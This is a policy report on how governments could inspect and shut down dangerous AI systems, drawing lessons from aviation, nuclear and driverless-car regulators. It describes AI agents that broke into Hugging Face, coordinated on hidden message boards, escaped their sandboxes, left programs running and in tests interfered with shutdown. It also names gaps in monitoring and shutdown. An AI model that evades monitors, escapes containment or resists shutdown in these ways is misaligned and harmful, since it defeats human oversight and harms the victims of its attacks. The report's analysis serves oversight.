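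The METR investigation shows how secrecy can work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed details about how it had trained and used the research model. It also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than a hundred. In return, METR could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had made any unacknowledged removals that were important to the conclusions, and it stated that there were none. A government inspector could go further by giving the authority the full report and the public an edited one.

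Making inspectors independent of the company they inspect is harder. OpenAI decided whether to let METR in, which dates to cover and when to release more records. METR took no fee apart from the free computing, and it praised OpenAI's openness. It stands by its conclusions, but it admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing.

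METR also depended on OpenAI's technology. The agents that read the transcripts for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had sometimes lied. An inspector could instead use another developer's model, but sending it the transcripts would expose OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. Running an open-weight model inside the secure room would keep the transcripts from competitors, though such a model might be less capable.

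A legal right of access would let inspectors, rather than the company, choose which questions to ask and which records to examine. American inspectors would still have to respect constitutional limits on searches.

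## How is an AI system shut down, and what can an order not reach?

If inspectors find that an AI system is dangerous, the authority that sent them has options besides switching it off. The developer can slow the model down, remove one of its abilities or restore an earlier version, and other companies can cut off the passwords, cloud accounts and electricity the system needs. Each of these measures leaves something running, and most also hurt users who have done nothing wrong.

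### From usage limits to a power cut

Suppose a shipping company's AI agent starts sending customer records to an unknown server. The table lists the available measures from mildest to strongest. The speeds are rough estimates for companies that have prepared.

| Measure | Who carries it out | Speed | What keeps running | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit use | Developer or cloud company | Minutes | The model, at a slower rate | Speed |
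| Disable one capability | Developer | Minutes to remove a tool; days to train a new filter | Every other capability | Tasks that need the capability, plus harmless requests that a filter blocks by mistake |
| Block accounts | Developer or cloud company | Minutes | The model for everyone else, including new accounts the culprit opens | Everything, for the blocked customer |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | The customer, or whoever runs the systems the agent logs in to | Minutes to hours | The agent itself, and any programs it has already started | The agent's legitimate work |
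| Return to an earlier version | Developer | Hours to a day or more | The older model, with its own faults | Newer abilities |
| Stop inference | Developer, and any cloud company with its own copy | Minutes to hours | Copies elsewhere, and programs that agents have left behind | The whole service |
| Halt training | Developer | Minutes for one run; days to find every run | Versions already in service | Little at first; later models arrive late |
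| Cut power | Data centre's owner or electricity supplier | Minutes to hours | Copies in other data centres | Every service in the building |

Developers already use the milder measures on their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

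The shipping company's best option is probably to revoke the agent's credentials, but that may not work immediately. Many online services give anyone who logs in a temporary pass, called an access token, and accept it until it expires. Microsoft's identity service issues tokens that last between 60 and 90 minutes by default. Unless the service receiving the token checks whether it has been cancelled, the agent could keep copying records for more than an hour.

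Going back to an earlier version can take a day. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Late on a Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable. Going back also helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

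Stopping inference halts every agent that runs on the model, whoever is using it. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT run in several data centres at once, as Vox has noted, so the developer has to stop the model in all of them. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would require officials writing the shutdown rules to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital would need to arrange such a backup before an emergency, because it could not build one within a few hours.

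Halting a training run is technically routine. Developers regularly save the model's state so they can restart after a fault. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. A company that stops a run on purpose loses only the work done since the last save, although its chips may sit idle.

Large data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when grid power is cut. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same time. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. An authority that wanted to stop a data centre by cutting its power would therefore need the owner to turn off the backup supply too, and should warn the grid operator first.

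### The stages of an order

An emergency order has five stages. Someone detects the danger, an official decides what to do, the order reaches the company, staff carry it out, and someone checks that they did.

In July 2026, OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity until eight days after they had broken into Hugging Face. By the end of that day, the agents also had full control of a group of computers inside the company, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Even if a shutdown had taken only one minute, it would have come eight days after the break-in. The agents had also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

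The authority also has to find out whose system it is dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In July, Hugging Face could not tell from its own records who was behind a real attack.

OpenAI has since set itself time limits for deciding whether to pause a model's activity. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent call. They are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes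 that it is a false alarm.

This rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. In June, staff had let the test continue. A government could use the same approach for a short suspension, though a suspension would be harder to justify for a public service with millions of users than for an internal test.

The order then has to reach someone who can act on it at any hour. In June the Commerce Department's letter arrived late on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic may have had only about 90 minutes to comply. The recipient also needs a way to check that the order is genuine, because otherwise someone could easily take a company's service offline with a forged one. Any cloud company that holds its own copy of the model needs an order too.

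Staff may then have to stop many separate things. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July. The next day it shut down the service that ran the isolated computers used in training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Staff still overlooked one version of the research model until 29 July.

An outsider can check whether a public service is off by sending it a request, but checking that a company has stopped using a model internally is harder. Inspectors would need a list of every copy, the logs of the computers that held them, and perhaps the data centre's electricity readings, since a large group of chips uses much less power when idle. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reported that some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so inspectors should use records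 that the model cannot alter.

### Preserving evidence and rehearsing

OpenAI's first attempt to deal with the problem shows why evidence matters. When the company rebuilt the server that agents had taken over in early July, it happened to erase the message board they had been using to cooperate. The leaders handling the incident did not yet know that the board existed or what it meant. By 8 July the agents had created another board and were back on the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

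A company that wipes a system before understanding it may therefore destroy the evidence and still leave the cause in place. It is usually safer to disconnect the machines from the network, copy their logs and memory, and only then turn them off. If people are in immediate danger, the company may have to turn the machines off first and lose whatever was in memory.

The weights need preserving too, as evidence and so that the company can restart the service if the order turns out to be a mistake. Someone could steal the stored weights or secretly put the model back to work. Encrypting them and giving two organisations separate keys, both needed to unlock them, would reduce that risk. The weights can be deleted, if necessary, once the investigation is over.

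In November 2026 California's expert panel recommended that developers prepare shutdown procedures covering training, autonomous agents and access to their systems. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, independent specialists would regularly test those procedures and check whether a model could resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. The proposals are not binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could not introduce bills to enact them until they returned on 7 December.

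A useful drill would include the customers. The developer might switch a model off for ten minutes at an announced time and see which hospitals' or banks' systems failed to move to a backup. It would also find out whether it can reach the person with the necessary passwords in the middle of the night. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommended this sort of preparation a year before the Hugging Face attack, calling on developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures.

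### What OpenAI's pauses involved

OpenAI's two pauses of reinforcement learning (RL) in the summer and autumn of 2026 are the best evidence of what happens when a leading developer halts training. In RL, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for succeeding. If the tasks involve writing code or using software, the model is already acting on real computers while it trains. The agents' first message board appeared during this kind of training, so pausing RL can stop dangerous actions as well as delay the next model.

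After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

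Many jobs involving GPT-6 Astra were still paused on 18 August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems. It moved safety research first. The company said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring also needs about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then OpenAI had barred internet access during this training and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

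During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, which let them escape their isolated computers, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says that it fixed these flaws before restarting, and that it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

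Outsiders had reason to be less confident. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The next day, OpenAI announced that it had restarted training more than three weeks earlier.

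OpenAI chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. Its experience suggests that a willing company can pause its riskiest training within days, but a government might face a company that disputed whether each job had to stop. The pauses also mainly affected work inside OpenAI, so they provide little evidence of the harm to customers if a popular model were unavailable for 11 days.

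In addition to OpenAI's pause, Anthropic had paused some of its own training by early September after hacks by rogue agents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Yet in February Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it. In its revised policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This argument is reasonable against a pause of many months, but much less persuasive against a stop of a week or two to repair a known fault. Anthropic's own behaviour in the summer suggests that it sees the difference.

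### Copies beyond the developer's reach

All the measures so far depend on the computers running the model being controlled by someone the authority can identify, which does not hold for open-weight models. When OpenAI delayed an open model in July 2025 for more safety checks, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could not take the model back once it was out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive.

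A government could still order Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the files, and tell cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. Removing the files would help most in the first hours after release, when few people have a copy. The order to cloud companies would make the model less convenient to use even later, because the largest open models need expensive groups of chips that most people have to rent. Neither order would reach a criminal group or foreign laboratory with its own computers. OpenAI expects open models to match the hacking ability of its July agents soon, so this gap may quickly become more serious.

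Some customers have their own copies of closed models. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini that organisations can run on their own premises without an internet connection. Google could not switch off such a copy remotely, so the authority would have to order the customer to do it or send someone to the building. These copies are much easier to shut down than copies of open-weight models because the developer has contracts showing who holds them.

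A thief who has stolen a model's weights will not respond to a shutdown order, will probably hide, and may have removed the model's safeguards. Investigators might look for the computing power that a frontier model needs, but the thief could rent it in small amounts or use computers abroad. Preventing the theft is the most reliable protection, and RAND's 2025 report on loss of control recommends that governments help strengthen the security around weights.

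Agents can leave things behind even when nobody copies the model. The July agents depended on OpenAI's servers for their reasoning, so they could make no new decisions once OpenAI stopped the model there. By then they had collected passwords and started programs on Hugging Face's machines. In one message on their board, an agent complained that another agent's programs were still reporting back every one to three minutes and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Some such programs can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Only the owners of the affected machines can remove them and change the stolen passwords, so a shutdown order needs to come with a warning to the victims.

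An authority may have no power over a foreign developer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the company had already published the weights of its main model, so anyone in Italy with suitable computers could still run it.

### Using cloud companies and chips

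Cloud companies could close part of this gap, because a few of them own much of the computing power that large models need. Their contracts already let them suspend customers but do not require them to stop a dangerous model on a government's order.

According to Al Bayan, California's proposals would require developers to work out their shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and would let the state order an immediate stop if a developer failed to act. In Britain, peers proposed an amendment that would have put duties directly on data centres, but the government rejected it.

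Duties on cloud companies seem the most practical of the available remedies. A cloud company can identify the customer, disconnect the machines and preserve their contents without new technology. But it may not know which model a customer is running, and checking would mean looking into the customer's private work. The duties would also miss developers that own their data centres, unless the law covered them too. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers.

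Controls built into chips could in theory go further. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way of verifying their location. This could help officials find smuggled chips, but it would not let them shut the chips down. Some researchers have proposed making chips work only with a valid digital licence, which the manufacturer or a government would renew every few weeks. A chip would stop working if its licence was not renewed. Such a system could stop a stolen model that no company controlled, if officials knew which chips it was using.

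The licence idea would do nothing about most chips already in use, and an order that took effect at the next renewal might come weeks too late. An attacker who obtained the keys could disable a country's data centres. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that any built-in kill switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit, shortly after China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected "back doors" in one of its chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, but the security problem is real. No working system appears to let a government switch off AI chips remotely, so the idea remains a research proposal and could not help in an emergency today.

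### If a rogue AI had spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American think tank RAND, examined a much worse case than the July attack. He assumed that an AI had spread, or was about to spread, to computers around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. He looked for measures the United States could take alone and quickly.

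Vermeer first considered exploding nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. He estimated that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, ordinary buildings might protect many of the computers inside. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold. The pulse would also damage power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

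Shutting down the internet would be less violent but might not work. The easiest target is probably the domain name system, which turns names such as openai.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its main servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once the copies stored on other servers had expired. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

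The United States could instead try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but many of those companies are foreign. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key undersea cables might disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private cables would still work. Any of these steps would contain the AI without removing it, and would make it harder for people to coordinate a response.

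Vermeer's last option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, while another would find and delete the AI's copies. He considers these tools speculative and warns that they might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concluded that none of the three options was likely to be reliable, and that it was best to prevent such a situation and plan with other countries beforehand. His argument is strong for the scenario he chose, but it doesn't mean ordinary shutdowns fail. He deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, and said authorities would probably do better to use them when they can identify the target. An order given while a model is still on its developer's servers is far more likely to succeed than any of the three options, which is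 a good reason to spend money on early detection.

### The US–China incident channel

A government's orders generally have no force outside its borders, which an AI agent can cross in less than a second. If an agent running in China attacked American hospitals, the US government could block some of the traffic and ask American companies to cut off accounts the agent was using, but it would need Chinese officials to stop the agent itself.

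In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, whereas the chip measures are still only proposals. The United States announced the channel on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, along with a broader dialogue on AI whose next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel does not give either government a right to inspect or stop a system in the other's territory.

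If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a US military attack. A prompt call to say that the company had lost control of the agent could prevent this dangerous misunderstanding. The caller could also pass on the addresses and passwords the agent was using, so that Chinese engineers could block it. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and logs that its own experts could check would help more than an assurance.

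The channel will also be useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined. Regular test calls between the technical staff who would handle an incident might make a refusal less likely, because they would already know one another and have less reason to treat a call as a political gesture.

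## How do regulators stop aircraft, reactors and driverless cars?

Governments have much more practice at stopping other dangerous machines than at stopping AI systems. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of one type within hours, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can take driverless cars off the road. All three oversee companies that need a licence or permit to operate, whereas American AI developers don't need one.

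### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737-8s, part of the new 737 MAX series.

The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and American law lets it reinspect a civil aircraft at any time. But Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the agency did not fully understand MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

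After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to a faulty sensor and let the model keep flying. Its analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. China and Indonesia did so on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. China's regulator noted that two newly delivered aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA (2019) told foreign authorities on 11 March that it would act if the data showed a need. Canada barred the MAX on 13 March, joining some 40 other countries, because satellite tracking showed possible but unproven similarities between the crashes, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia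 crash*. The United States grounded it a few hours later. AIN (2019), an aviation news service, described the FAA as the last authority in the world still allowing the aircraft to fly.

The FAA changed its position because of two pieces of evidence, according to its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Wreckage from the Ethiopian crash showed how the aircraft had been configured just after take-off, and refined satellite data showed its flight path more clearly. Together they indicated "some similarities" with the Lion Air crash, so a shared cause was possible. The FAA had not established that cause and still expected to examine the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, as GeekWire reported. By law, the head of the FAA only had to determine that an emergency existed and needed immediate action.

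Daniel Elwell, the acting head, signed the order, which took effect immediately. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. Airlines could get special permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair, and Boeing could get experimental certificates to test design changes. An airline that disobeyed could lose its right to operate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, which stayed in force unless the court suspended it.

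The grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA replaced it with a directive that required airlines to correct each aircraft before flying it again. The main correction was to MCAS, which now compares two sensors and can push the nose down only once for each high reading. Airlines also had to train pilots and carry out maintenance. The *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* let foreign aircraft return to American airspace too, but the FAA would restrict those from countries that required neither the new design nor an equally safe alternative. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, allowed such restrictions, but no comparable treaty covers AI models.

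### The reactor operators who fell asleep

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the plant's owner must give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular employees have, once they have shown identification and met the security and safety rules. When the NRC was drafting its rule on resident inspectors, somebody objected that such access would amount to an unconstitutional search without a warrant. The NRC replied that every licence holder had consented in advance to lawful inspections.

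Resident inspectors did not stop operators from neglecting their duties at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. On 24 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip about the plant's control room. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) recorded that operators had at times slept, played video games or left the control room area unattended.

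The next day, the NRC began keeping inspectors in the control room almost continuously. The inspectors also found the night shift hard. The company passed on a claim that an operator had twice woken a sleeping inspector. Gutierrez (1987) reported the claim to the NRC's regional head in *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*. An internal NRC investigation did not substantiate it, but found that the inspector had become very tired and left the room to revive himself.

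An NRC investigator interviewed witnesses over the weekend. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote in a memo praising the work that the interviews had established an immediate safety concern and enabled officials to decide on a shutdown. He issued the order on 31 March. It gave the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already off for refuelling.

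The NRC found that control room staff had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that three of the four operators once fell asleep at the same time as the superintendent in charge of their shift. The NRC concluded that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. There had been no accident, and the NRC did not have to show that the reactor was faulty or that a disaster was imminent to issue the order.

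The NRC had seen warning signs much earlier. In June 1985 an inspector saw an operator sitting at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. Thomas Murley, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, told Maryland's members of Congress in 1988 that the operator said he had only been pretending to be asleep to fool the inspector. In 1986 the NRC proposed a $200,000 fine for a series of operators' errors. By the time of the shutdown the company had paid $485,000 in penalties over the plant's history, according to the GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989).

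The Peach Bottom case suggests that evaluators embedded in an AI company won't notice everything. Inspectors had worked at the nuclear plant for years, but it took a tip to reveal how common sleeping on duty was. Once the tip arrived, the inspectors' access helped the NRC check it and act within a week.

A company can challenge an immediately effective order but must obey it in the meantime. Under current federal regulations (eCFR), it can demand a hearing and ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect on the grounds that the evidence is inadequate. The NRC (2015) confirmed in a rule that the company must start this challenge and present evidence, although the NRC's staff ultimately bear the burden of persuasion.

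Restarting the Peach Bottom nuclear plant took two years. Philadelphia Electric Company submitted a restart plan in August 1987, but the NRC paused its review in October because the plan did not address the company's failure to find and fix its own problems. In a revised plan, the company traced nine issues to four causes, including poor leadership at the plant and headquarters' slowness to recognize the problem. The NRC accepted the revision in October 1988 in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). By then the company had replaced the plant's whole chain of operations managers.

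The commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant reopen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The company still had to complete a technical checklist before reaching full power. GAO thought the NRC's actions appeared reasonable but found that the agency had lacked criteria for what should happen after a shutdown. The NRC adopted restart guidelines in March 1990, according to GAO. By then it had also begun allowing unannounced inspections, and plant staff may no longer warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

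### Cruise and the missing video

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering driverless cars to the public. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held all three in 2023. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the state's Public Utilities Commission also had authority over Cruise's service. The DMV had no resident inspectors, unlike the NRC, and depended heavily on what Cruise chose to show it.

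At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over. It stopped, then began to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

DMV officials and the highway patrol met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV, the company's video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV heard about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

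Cruise insisted that it had shared the full video. A law firm that it hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play all of it for regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some of them from seeing the end. The firm also found that staff had not told the regulators that the car dragged the woman. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal settlement that it had submitted a false report about the crash to federal regulators. Even if the law firm's account is right, Cruise left out the most important fact about the car's behaviour, which a regulator with direct access to the car's records could have learned from them.

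Bernard Soriano, a deputy director of the DMV, signed two suspension orders on 24 October. The first covered the public service, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second covered driverless testing. The car in the accident had been operating under the public-service permit, but the California DMV (2023) reasoned that test cars might respond to an accident in the same way. Cruise could still test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), so it could work on the fault without putting an unsupervised car on the road.

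Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning, according to KQED, and said it would stop all its driverless operations in San Francisco. *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reported that the company stopped them everywhere else later that week. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the suspension of its public service, which the DMV would then have to hold within 21 days, and 60 days to request one on testing. Neither request would have delayed the suspension, which had no end date. Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the problems.

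In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, which had misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. Cruise later returned to California's roads with safety drivers, but it had not resumed driverless service there when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What a licence adds

In the Peach Bottom and Cruise cases, permission to operate depended on the company continuing to satisfy the regulator. The regulator could therefore suspend that permission over serious doubts, and the company had to resolve them before restarting. The FAA issued its order under a general emergency power over aviation, but the order was easy to enforce because airlines need certificates to fly.

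The Commerce Department had nothing like this in June 2026 and relied on export rules that may not cover the use of a model. If Anthropic had held a licence to run frontier models, with conditions for suspending it, the two sides could still have argued about the evidence, but the government's authority would have been much clearer.

A licence can also set practical requirements in advance, such as keeping certain records, admitting inspectors and having somebody available at night who can carry out an order. The NRC's reply about searches suggests that consent given through a licence would help protect inspections of AI companies from constitutional challenges, though a court might reject a condition that gave inspectors unlimited access.

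Licensing has drawbacks. An official who can withdraw a company's right to operate can also use that power to punish it, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. An approval process may also delay useful models and favour companies that can afford lawyers. Regulators can still approve a dangerous design, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The government could suspend AI systems quickly without having to approve every model. It could license the few companies that build frontier models, on condition that they allow inspections and can stop their systems when ordered to. This seems the most useful idea to take from the three cases. Regulators could still decide separately whether any models need approval before release.

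### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FAA knew how many aircraft it had to stop. Louisville Public Media (2019) reported that 74 of the affected aircraft were registered in the United States and 387 worldwide. Anyone could see whether one was parked. Copies of a hosted AI model are harder to count because a developer can start new ones in minutes, though a licence could require the developer to keep an up-to-date inventory. Nobody could compile a complete inventory of the copies of an open-weight model.

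Both crashes involved the 737-8, but the FAA also grounded the larger 737-9 because the designs were nearly identical. Two copies of an AI model with the same weights are even more alike, so a dangerous ability found in one is good evidence that the other has it too. But their safeguards and tools may differ, as those of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, so a regulator might have good reason to stop only one of them.

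Finding and fixing the cause of a failure is much harder in AI systems than in aircraft. Engineers could identify what MCAS had done, change it and test the result in flight. OpenAI and METR both studied the July attack on Hugging Face closely and still disagreed about what the agents had been trying to achieve. An AI model might also behave better because it has detected a test, which an aircraft can't do.

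Peach Bottom is a better guide to this problem because the NRC had no single test to prove that the operators would stay awake. It looked for changes in management and planned to watch the restart closely. Murley described round-the-clock inspections and a series of "hold points" that the company could not pass without permission. An AI model could return in the same way, first to a small group of users and then to more if the logs showed no further trouble. Anthropic's models also came back in stages, but the public could not see what evidence justified each stage.

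The FAA's exceptions to its grounding order would also work well for AI. The FAA allowed test flights without passengers so that Boeing could look for a repair while the grounding continued. An order against an AI model should likewise let investigators run it on isolated computers, which METR could not do with OpenAI's research model. The FAA also let aircraft land safely. An AI agent may need a similar exception, since stopping it halfway through moving a hospital's records might do more harm than letting it finish. That exception should not apply if the agent is attacking the hospital.

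These regulators were also slow compared with how fast an AI incident can unfold. The FAA acted three days after the second crash, and the NRC took a week to act on its tip. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the accident and 11 days after receiving the full video. OpenAI's agents carried out their attack on Hugging Face in about three days. A regulator that had to wait for Hugging Face to report the attack, and then for OpenAI to explain it, would probably have acted too late.

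Users had good substitutes in all three cases. Southwest had more MAX aircraft than any other American airline, but it could keep flying because only 34 of its about 750 planes were MAXs. Other power stations could supply electricity while Peach Bottom was shut, and people in San Francisco could take an ordinary taxi. Many Fable 5 users could also switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, but a business that had built its software around Fable might need weeks to adapt and test a replacement.

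Substitutes are less helpful if they have the same fault. In March 1979 the NRC closed five reactors because engineers had used a faulty computer program to calculate whether the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake. The closures did not cause a national power shortage because the country had about 70 reactors and many other power stations. In AI, a few developers serve much of the market, and their models may share weaknesses. According to Anthropic, other models could reproduce the exploit behind the Fable order. If so, a regulator that suspended models for that ability alone would have had to suspend the substitutes too.

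## How do emergency powers over networks, power grids and finance work?

Governments have emergency powers over phone networks, electricity grids and banks. Some of these powers force a service to keep running rather than stop it. These services are harder to replace than a grounded aircraft model, because passengers can usually take another plane. Cutting off a network, grid or bank can hurt people who had nothing to do with the original danger, for example by leaving them unable to call an ambulance.

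### The president's war powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the American president close communications facilities or take them over. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes it as "little used and largely forgotten". Under *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, the president can close a radio station after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, but can close a wire facility only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) says the powers apply in wartime or a national emergency, but the national emergency condition covers only radio.

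This difference matters for AI because data centres connect to the internet mainly by cable. If an American company lost control of an agent, the president would have to call that a threat of war before he could use his power over wire communications. Even then, closing a communications facility would cut the data centre's links but might leave the model running inside.

The wire power ends six months after the war or threat does. Congress may end it sooner by a resolution that does not need the president's signature, although a 1983 Supreme Court ruling probably makes such resolutions unenforceable. If the government takes over a facility, it must pay the owner. An owner who rejects the amount offered gets 75% of it and can sue for more. The section does not provide for payment if the president only closes a facility. A company that disobeys usually faces a fine of up to $5,000, and a person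 can go to prison for up to a year.

### Cutting off mobile phones

After the July 2005 London transport bombings, New York officials feared that attackers might set off bombs by phone, so they cut mobile service in several road tunnels without warning the phone companies. The federal government then wrote a common procedure for such shutdowns, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), and approved it in March 2006. Investigators concluded that the London bombers had set off their bombs by hand, but the D.C. Circuit's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015) repeats the earlier belief that they used phones.

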